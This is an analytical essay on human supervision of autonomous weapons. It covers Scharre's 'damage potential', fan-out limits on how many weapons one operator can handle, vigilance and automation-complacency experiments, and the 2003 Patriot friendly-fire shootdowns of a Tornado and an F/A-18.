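The same supervisor, with the same delay, can be a valuable safeguard on one weapon and useless on another. After the first error, a supervisor can prevent the most harm if the weapon attacks slowly and carries many munitions. A single-use weapon like the Harpy attacks once, so the supervisor has to stop it before impact. A designer can also reduce the damage without shortening the supervisor's delay, for example by slowing the rate of attack or capping the number of attacks.

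For the ship's gun, counting attacks is more useful than counting rounds. At its higher rate, the gun fires 75 rounds a second, so 17 seconds of continuous fire would use 1,275 of its 1,550 rounds. The gun might fire all of them at one aircraft that a fraction of them would have destroyed. Stopping it with 275 rounds left helps only if it would have fired them at something else.

### What a weapon can do before anyone regains control

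Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, centres his argument about operational risk on the time a supervisor has to intervene. He uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on how dangerous each attack is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

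To show the effect, he compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He imagines that all four have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong attacks before a person can correct the fault |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | About four and a half minutes of flight, aimed at a known or likely radar | One; the operator then stops firing them |
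| Harpy, a loitering weapon | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One for each Harpy already in the air, if nobody can recall them |
| Drone that asks a person to approve each target | A wide area | Few; a missile may still go astray after approval |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

The drone that asks for approval shows why Scharre prefers a human in the loop. The drone waits while the operator thinks, so a slow operator delays the attack but doesn't cause extra wrong attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon keeps attacking while the operator thinks.

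Scharre values the operator mainly as someone who can keep one accident from turning into many. He doesn't claim that people reliably prevent failures, and he accepts that an operator may realise something is wrong only after the damage has begun, as happened when Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Scharre worries more as the number of weapons grows, because identical weapons share their flaws. If 20 drones with the same fault each attack a wrong target once a minute, and the crew needs three minutes to shut them all down, they make 60 wrong attacks. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre points out that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

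One objection is that damage potential measures how bad a failure could be but not how often failures happen. For example, an autonomous drone that failed in one mission in 10,000 and made 20 wrong attacks each time would average 0.002 wrong attacks per mission. A drone with a human in the loop that made one wrong attack in every 200 missions would average 0.005. On these numbers, a commander who wanted to minimise total wrong attacks would choose the autonomous drone.

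Scharre has two answers. First, harm can grow faster than the number of attacks. One attack on a neutral ship during a crisis might lead to an apology, while 20 might lead to a war. Second, nobody may know that the failure rate is one in 10,000, since rare failures in complicated systems are hard to predict and tests cover only some of the situations a weapon will meet. The commander would then be comparing a known error rate with a guess. This is a good reason for caution about weapons that can make many attacks, but a much weaker one for a weapon with a single warhead and a few minutes of flight.

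The argument also supports human-on-the-loop supervision less than it might seem to. Scharre says a supervised system can still have a high damage potential if it acts much faster than people can react. If the drone would otherwise make 20 wrong attacks, a supervisor who can stop it after the first removes most of the danger, but one who can stop it only after the 18th leaves it nearly as dangerous as an unsupervised drone.

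### One supervisor and many weapons

So far, each weapon has had its own supervisor. If one person has to look after several, the usual starting point is *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in a way that comes to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it, and "interaction effort" is a more general form of this measure. Suppose each loitering munition can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. An operator can attend to nine others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle ten.

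Ten is probably too many, even if nothing unusual happens. Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* that an operator with many robots also has to work out which one needs attention next and remember what it was doing, and both tasks take longer as the number grows. They measured how long simulated robots could run by themselves, but people left them alone for less time than that. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks because they didn't trust it. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots one person can handle. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit, and people fall further below it the more they misjudge how long the robot can manage alone.

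Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation of several unmanned aircraft to estimate how much predictions overstate an operator's capacity when they leave out the time each aircraft spends waiting for the operator. Including that time reduced predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Capacity fell by 36 per cent even under management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects, and which is the arrangement closest to supervising an autonomous weapon. If the same reductions applied to an operator predicted to handle ten munitions, that operator could handle three, or about six under management by exception.

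These estimates still assume that the weapons mostly need help at different times. In a presentation on this approach, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) separate the time an aircraft waits because its operator is busy with others from the time he needs to understand and solve its problem. In ordinary use, the queue may be short. But if ten munitions share a software flaw and the enemy switches on a decoy that triggers it, all ten need the operator at once. If he deals with one a minute, the tenth waits nine minutes before he looks at it. If each fault leaves him a little over three minutes to intervene, he can save the targets of only three of the ten munitions.

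Delays in stopping faulty weapons do more harm if the weapons can attack repeatedly. Suppose ten drones each attack a wrong target once a minute, and the operator takes a minute to stop each one. The first makes one wrong attack, the second two, and so on, for a total of 55. Ten faulty drones make 55 times as many wrong attacks as one would, because each keeps attacking until the operator stops it. A switch that stopped all ten in the first minute would reduce the total to about ten, if the operator realised that they had the same fault and could do without all of them.

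Fan-out also comes from work on robots that do little harm when ignored. The robot in Olsen and Goodrich's main example stops at a rock or tree and waits for instructions, but a faulty weapon may carry on. Neglect time, the time a weapon is left unattended, therefore has to be short enough for the supervisor to catch a fault before it does harm, however well the weapon usually works. If a fault does harm after 30 seconds and dealing with it takes 20, the supervisor can look away for at most 10. If each look takes 5 seconds, the formula gives three weapons, provided no two go wrong at once.

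### When the weapon is slow

A supervisor has a much easier task with a munition that circles for hours. If it reports which radar it has chosen and then circles for another ten minutes before it dives, the supervisor can look at the video, consult a map, telephone someone who knows the area and call off the attack with several minutes to spare. The supervisor could have been doing something else when the report came in.

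Suppose that a watcher needs 17 seconds to stop a weapon, and an officer responding to an alarm needs 60, because he has to reach the panel and catch up on what has happened. Both would be too late if the weapon could be stopped only in the first 10 seconds, and both would be in time if they had ten minutes. Constant watching makes a difference only when the time available is between 17 and 60 seconds.

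If no machine detects a fault, no alarm sounds, and the alternative to constant watching is periodic checks. Compared with a check every ten minutes, constant watching can allow a supervisor to intervene in time when the time available is anywhere from 17 seconds to more than ten minutes. How worthwhile constant watching is therefore depends heavily on how many faults an alarm would miss.

A long flight can still leave the supervisor little time to intervene. The Harpy may search for hours and then spend less than a minute diving at the wrong radar. If nobody can tell which radar it has chosen until it dives, the supervisor has less than a minute to stop it. The hours of searching help only if an error shows before the dive, such as the weapon drifting out of its area, or if the supervisor learns from elsewhere that the enemy has moved a radar into a hospital yard.

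Still, an attentive person can sometimes intervene within seconds. Scharre describes how, during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of a US F-15E was guiding a bomb by video towards what they had been told was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the bomb and steered it into an empty field. The crew later found a church on the recording, but nothing they could positively identify as a radar.

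The operator took about nine seconds to decide after the picture became clearer. But he was steering the bomb himself and already looking at the target, so he didn't have to notice anything or catch up first, and he had a field to aim for. We should not expect someone in the fifth hour of watching several weapons to do as well as a person controlling one.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts an intervention as successful if it comes in time, even though the officer may stop the wrong attack or cancel a right one. It also treats the window and the delay as independent. They probably aren't, because an officer who knows he has ten seconds may spend less time questioning the machine, and decide faster but worse.

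The window and the officer's delay also depend on the enemy. An attacker can fly missiles lower to shorten the window, send several from different directions to divide the officer's attention, or jam the link to a distant weapon so that the command to stop never arrives. A navy that measures its officers' delay on a quiet day with one target will therefore underestimate their delay during an attack.

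Automation can also delay the first sign of trouble. UNIDIR notes that people who hand tasks to a machine may lose the flexibility to correct small failures before they grow. A sailor aiming a gun by hand might notice that its sight was slightly off. If a computer compensates for the error without alerting anyone, the officer's time to intervene begins only when the computer can no longer compensate and the gun's aim is already badly off.

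Finally, the rate of attack may not be constant. In the stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way, which he called a "flash war". If two navies' autonomous weapons answer each other's fire, each wrong attack can trigger more, and multiplying the starting rate by the delay will underestimate the number of wrong attacks. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but two navies at war have no outside body that can halt their weapons.

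## Experiments on people who watch over automated systems

In the earlier example, the officer took 4 seconds to notice that the gun's computer had relabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, but he might not have noticed at all. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often people miss things when they watch a machine for a long time. They have found that attention fades during a long watch, and that people who are busy with other work often fail to check a machine they have come to rely on.

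### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their aircraft's radar. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), he looked at the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

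Although the task was very simple, people missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover during the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour then did as well as they had at the start.

Mackworth also tested whether people watch better when more seems to be at stake. He showed one group a second board with an aircraft on it, told them the aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, and warned them to expect more signals then. This made no difference. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder.

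Shalev describes the call as a motivating message. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats it as an interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Under either interpretation, a captain who tells the gun's supervisor at the start of a watch to stay alert probably achieves very little.

The same review reproduces results from three laboratories that gave their watchers about 30 signals an hour. In the best laboratory, people caught about 85 per cent of the signals at the start and about 75 per cent at the end. In the other two, the rate fell from about 67 per cent to slightly above 50 after 120 minutes, and from about 72 per cent to slightly above 50 after 80 minutes. The starting figures matter as much as the decline, because people in these two laboratories were missing about three signals in ten from the start.

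These are group averages, and individuals vary a lot. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the smooth curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, seldom fits any one person well, and that some experiments find no decline at all. A navy that relieves every officer after 30 minutes will relieve some too late and others sooner than they need.

### Missing a fault and hesitating to report it

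People may catch fewer faults because they see less, because they want more evidence before they report a fault, or because they have stopped looking. The reason matters for weapons because a supervisor can also stop attacks that were correct.

Signal detection theory separates a watcher's *sensitivity*, his ability to tell a fault from normal behaviour, from his *criterion*, the amount of evidence he wants before he reports one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

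d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real faults that the person watching reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal events that the person reports as faults. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose that a supervisor watches 1,000 engagements, 10 of which are wrong. When he is fresh, he stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. After an hour he stops only 53 per cent of the wrong ones. Any of three changes could produce that fall, with different effects on the correct attacks:

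| State of the supervisor | Wrong attacks he stops, of 10 | Correct attacks he stops, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 8 | 99 |
| Wants more evidence (d′ still 2.1) | 5 | 20 |
| Distinguishes less well (d′ about 1.35) | 5 | 99 |
| Pays no attention a third of the time | 5 | 66 |

The supervisor who wants more evidence before stopping an attack lets three more wrong attacks through but avoids 79 mistaken stops. If each mistaken stop exposes the ship to a real missile, this may be an improvement.

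Some reluctance is in fact rational. To do the least harm on average, a supervisor should stop an attack only if what he sees favours an error by more than

(correct attacks ÷ wrong attacks) × (harm of a mistaken stop ÷ harm of a wrong attack)

If a weapon makes 99 correct attacks for each wrong one, and a mistaken stop does as much harm as a wrong attack, the supervisor should intervene only when what he sees is at least 99 times as likely if the attack is wrong as if it is correct. If a wrong attack does ten times as much harm as a mistaken stop, the threshold falls to about ten. Both thresholds rise about tenfold if the weapon improves until only one attack in 1,000 is wrong. A sensible supervisor should therefore be more reluctant to overrule a better weapon, and he will let through a larger share of its remaining errors.

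People watching for faults seem to respond to how common the faults are. In a 1969 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. They varied the share of such rows between 2 and 36 per cent. When these rows were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

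Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes over the course of a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people grew more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using versions of the clock test, found that they became less able to detect one. One difference between the studies was that Mackworth and Taylor's participants had to answer every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less.

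Recent work mostly attributes the decline in vigilance to reluctance and lapses of attention. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reran an earlier experiment with a preregistered analysis and again found that these two causes explained most of the decline. Other evidence is less clear. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reports an attempt to repeat a 2016 experiment in which people watched for words with a certain kind of meaning. The original results were replicated with corrected measures of signal detection, but not with the traditional ones.

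Performance is especially hard to measure on a continuous display like a radar picture, because nobody can say how many chances for a false alarm there were. Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* examined how the length of time that researchers count as one decision affects d′. If a watcher raises five false alarms in an hour, his false alarm rate is about 0.7 per cent if researchers count every five seconds as one decision and 0.14 per cent if they count every second, so the same hour gives two different values of d′.

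The remedy depends on why an officer fails to intervene at the end of his watch. If he still sees the mislabelled aircraft but holds back because he isn't sure, his commander can tell him to stop the gun on weaker suspicion, though this will lead to more mistaken stops. That order won't help if his attention has wandered.

### People who rely on the machine

Mackworth's participants only had to watch the clock. A supervisor on a warship may also have to answer radio calls and read other displays. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied a situation closer to the supervisor's. They gave 24 adults aged 19 to 43 a simple flight simulator with three tasks. Participants did two by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and balancing the fuel between tanks. A computer did the third, watching four gauges and correcting any that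 drifted out of range.

The computer missed some of the faults, and the participants had to catch those by pressing a key. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds unless the computer or the participant dealt with it first, so participants had ten seconds to intervene.

For some participants, the computer missed the same number of faults throughout, either two or seven in every 16. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in each of the 11 ten-minute blocks that followed, people with the changing computer caught significantly more of its misses. They caught over 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant computer stayed low.

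For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the computer's fault detection. People who had worked with the constant computer then caught more faults than before, but fewer than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues call this *complacency*. The experimenters had told the participants that the computer wasn't perfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but had also told them to focus on the two manual tasks. Whenever the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on above the gauges, so participants had to disregard the light to catch the fault. Automation bias can cause errors in this situation.

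People whose computer missed seven of every 16 faults caught about the same share of its misses as people whose computer missed two. Detection depended on whether the error rate changed, not on how high it was. But with only 24 participants split among the groups, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference between the effects of the two error rates.

The experiment also shows how a supervisor's weakness can stay hidden. Suppose a participant catches 40 per cent of the faults the computer misses. If the computer deals with 14 faults in 16, the two together deal with about 93 per cent. When the computer fails completely, the total drops to 40 per cent. A navy that judged its crews by the combined performance of gun and supervisor would therefore learn almost nothing about the supervisor. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance after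 a total failure even with automation that had been 99 per cent reliable or better.

The later *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same pattern from two experiments with 40 people in total, with a substantial gap after about 20 minutes. The two papers probably share participants, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The later paper adds an important control in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

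This suggests that the gun's supervisor should have no other tasks, but Mackworth's participants had none either, and their performance declined within half an hour. The gauge faults may have been easier to keep looking for, since they came more often than most clock signals and the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, one experiment found a clear decline under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though later work has not always reproduced this. Nobody yet knows how much extra work would keep a naval officer alert without distracting him from the gun.

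### Taking the task back

A supervisor who notices a fault may have to take over the job. The 1992 report includes a separate experiment on this, with another 24 young adults on the same simulator. Eighteen of them did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then took it back for ten. They repeated the cycle four times. The other six were a comparison group and never had any of the tasks automated.

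The results are mildly encouraging. After taking the task back from the computer, people showed no significant or lasting drop in performance compared with before they gave it up. They also did better at some of the other tasks while the computer was doing one, although this benefit shrank with practice.

However, the joystick results are a poor guide to how well an officer could take over a weapon, because the experimenters averaged each person's error over a whole ten-minute block. Someone who made large errors for the first 20 seconds and small ones for the remaining 580 would still have a good average. The officer in the earlier example has about 22 seconds before the gun fires at the faster missile, so nearly all his time to intervene falls within those first 20 seconds. The participants also knew when they would get the task back, whereas an officer would have to take over whenever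 a fault occurred.

The experimenters also checked how closely people followed the task they had handed over to the computer. They built small irregularities into the computer's work, such as a slow drift of the target, and afterwards asked participants what they had noticed. People reported 50 per cent of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauges and 25 per cent in the fuel system. Parasuraman and colleagues judged this adequate for the first two tasks. Participants had to recall the irregularities at the end of a block and had little encouragement to look for them, so the figures may understate what they saw at the time. Even so, an officer who missed half of a radar's small irregularities would have much less information to help them recognise a serious one.

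*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving that consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events as a journey goes on, even in realistic conditions where missing one would be dangerous.

### What helps, and by how much

Researchers have tried many ways to keep watchers alert. Most results come from laboratory tasks like Mackworth's. Several of these methods would be awkward to use with a weapon.

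| Remedy | Effect in experiments | Difficulty with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A half-hour break after half an hour | Full recovery on the clock test | Somebody else has to watch meanwhile |
| A 30-second interruption every five minutes | Much smaller decline in detections and in speed of response | A fault may begin during the interruption |
| Telling people how they are doing | Less decline or none | Real faults are too rare to give them much to hear about |
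| More conspicuous signals | Smaller decline | Designers must know in advance what a fault looks like |
| Sounds instead of images | Better performance | Something has to convert the fault into a sound |
| Rewards | Better performance, but only briefly | Most of the watch falls outside the brief improvement |
| Urging people to pay attention | None | None, but also no benefit |

Breaks have the best support, but they increase the number of supervisors needed. If people can watch well for about half an hour and then need half an hour off, a weapon needs two supervisors on duty to keep one alert. A loitering weapon that searches for nine hours would need two officers taking nine turns each. A ship's gun that stays in automatic mode day and night would need six, if each worked an eight-hour shift. Each handover also brings in someone who has not followed events for the past half hour.

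Short breaks take less time away from the watch. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which people watched a clock-like device and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, they detected fewer of the clock's signals and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. Thirty seconds off every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. An officer who did the same would be absent for about a tenth of his watch, but this may still be worthwhile, since the performance of watchers in the three laboratories fell by 10 to 20 percentage points over theirs. It would not be worthwhile for a weapon whose faults tend to occur during enemy attacks, unless the officer could postpone his break until the attack was over.

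Feedback is the hardest remedy to apply to real weapons. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows when each signal occurred and can tell watchers how well they are doing, but an officer whose gun works correctly for a year gets no feedback. One solution would be to show false faults on his display occasionally and tell him afterwards which ones he caught. This might also counter the complacency that steady reliability produced in the gauge experiment, without making the gun less reliable.

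Planted faults create risks, because an officer who has seen 50 of them may mistake the first real fault for another test, or may respond to a planted fault by switching off a live gun while a missile is approaching. A navy could use them only if the display removed the fault as soon as the officer reacted, before his command reached the gun. None of the experiments described here tried this on a weapon.

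Like alarms, remedies that use colour or sound to make faults easier to perceive only help with faults that somebody has already thought of. A display can flash when the gun turns towards a friendly ship that has identified itself, but not when the computer has mistaken a friendly ship for a hostile one, because the display gets its labels from the same computer.

### From the laboratory to a ship at war

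Some researchers doubt that the laboratory results apply to real work. Hancock calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, meaning that the experimenter causes it by forcing people to watch something pointless. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses his objection and replies that similar declines appear in realistic driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* likewise points to a large military sample in which declining performance was associated with mind wandering during a task of only 20 minutes. Even if Hancock's explanation is correct, it may offer little comfort, because a navy that orders an officer to watch a panel for four hours while nothing happens is also forcing someone to watch something that seems pointless.

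A stronger objection is that supervising a weapon isn't much like watching a clock. The officer has to judge what a radar track means, and experiments on judgements of meaning have produced less consistent results than experiments on sights and sounds. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed participants four three-digit readings for a second and a half at a time and asked them to judge whether the numbers as a group were high enough to count as a signal. In the last four minutes, participants' attention lapsed more often than in the first four and they were less inclined to guess that there was a signal, but they were also more precise when they were paying attention. These effects partly cancelled out, and overall performance changed only modestly.

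That result is encouraging for supervisors, but signals in this experiment were frequent. One set of readings in five was a signal, so one came every seven or eight seconds on average, compared with every 100 seconds on Mackworth's clock. In the gauge experiment, people with the more reliable constant computer had to catch a miss about every five minutes. If a ship's gun picks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements and its crew runs ten engagements a month, counting exercises, its supervisor can expect to see one error in about eight years.

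The experiments with rarer signals suggest that the officer will do worse than the laboratory watchers. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* summarises earlier work in which people missed rare targets more often than frequent ones and responded to them more slowly, and this difference grew with time on the task. It would be unwise to estimate his performance by extrapolating from one signal every few minutes to one every few years, but these experiments give no reason to expect him to catch 80 per cent.

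Danger could improve or worsen an officer's performance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* links both very low and very high arousal to poor performance, so the prospect of an attack might make a bored officer more alert, while the attack itself might overwhelm him. Mackworth's imaginary danger zone did not improve his participants' performance, but they knew they were in no real danger.

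A trained officer also knows his equipment better than someone using a simulator for the first time, and has a stronger reason to care. But the people in the clock and gauge experiments knew exactly what a fault looked like and only had to report it or press a key. The officer has to decide within seconds whether something is a fault, possibly one he has never seen before, while he controls the ship's last defence.

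## Accidents with supervised air-defence weapons

Crews of real air-defence weapons have much stronger reasons to pay attention than laboratory volunteers, whose missed faults kill nobody. Yet some trained crews have shot down their own side's aircraft. The questions for each accident are who was supervising, what they saw, how long they had to act, whether they could have stopped the weapon, and what ended the harm.

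The best-documented accidents involve Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based missile system against aircraft and incoming missiles. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

### How a crew controls Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). In either mode, the operator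 can abort a missile in flight.

Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. People would accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what the computer does next.

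### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no answer, so they fired in self-defence.

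On this account the crew launched the missile themselves, which gave them more control than a supervisor on the loop has. They had about a minute to decide. The board of inquiry also concluded that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the aircraft even if the crew had not recognised the error.

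But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also generic, and so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought that with a fuller picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working.

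The transponder had probably lost power without the Tornado's crew knowing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to this failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes, along with the training, the software and the missing communications, none of which a more reliable transponder would fix.

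The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was working without proper contact with its headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". The magazine took this as advice against automatic mode, but the Army may have meant batteries cut off from headquarters. Taking a battery out of automatic mode gives its crew more control, but the crew that fired on the Tornado mostly lacked information, which a connection to headquarters provides.

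Sources disagree about how long the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, in a passage about how little time ballistic missiles leave. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that runs from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction and so includes the missile's flight. The British board's figure of one minute is probably the best estimate of the decision time, because the board had the witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. With a minute, the crew could perhaps have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, while ten seconds would have left time for little except accepting or rejecting the computer's label.

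### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, and it had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If that is right, nobody was supervising the weapon. Continuous supervision is possible only where the supervisor can survive, and a control van beside a radar that the enemy wants to destroy may not be safe enough.

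The targeted pilot ended the incident by attacking the weapon. We don't know whether this saved the pilot's life, because a radar lock comes before a launch and the published accounts don't mention a launch. The attack disabled an Army radar during an invasion.

### Launchers on standby, and the F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

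| Launcher status | In semi-automatic mode | In automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Ready | Fires if an operator authorises it | Fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a new type of missile, which searches for the target with its own seeker at the end of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

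The standby order was a sensible restraint while the launchers stayed on standby. The commanders had planned to take a second look after the launchers were ready and before they fired. But someone at another post had earlier set the system to automatic mode, in which the launchers fired as soon as they were ready, so the order to get ready became an order to fire. UNIDIR calls parts of a system "tightly coupled" when a change in one immediately affects another.

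Switching to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers would have let the director prepare without also approving the attack, although Hawley considers that mode inadequate against ballistic missiles. A separate hold-fire command that stayed in force after the launchers were ready might have done the same.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which the missiles were fired deliberately. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

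Outsiders can't determine which account is right because the full inquiry reports are classified. Hawley's account better explains why the standby order failed, and he discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. In both accounts, several people at different posts believed there was a missile when there wasn't. If the same interference or shared data misled them all, the second battery's report made them more confident without giving them independent evidence. Adding supervisors helps only if they have different information.

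An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias and doubts that the crew even knew an aircraft was there. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not punish anyone.

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

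### What Hawley found about the crews

Two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) by US Patriot units in the war were against friendly aircraft. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and observed crews in training.

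The team traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes confused one kind of target with another, but developers hadn't fully fixed this and the crews' training didn't cover it. Everyone assumed the operators would compensate, without testing whether they could. After 1991 the Army had even reduced its crews' training and experience. It drilled crews in fixed routines and judged them on how well they performed them, so a crew could pass every test without ever questioning the computer.

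The crews therefore relied too heavily on automation, like the participants in the gauge experiment, but they did so because the Army had trained them to. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the official rules on human control.

Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, show why trusting the computer was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,500, it would have been right about more than 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties but still produced about nine false missiles. About half the missiles on crews' displays would then have been friendly aircraft.

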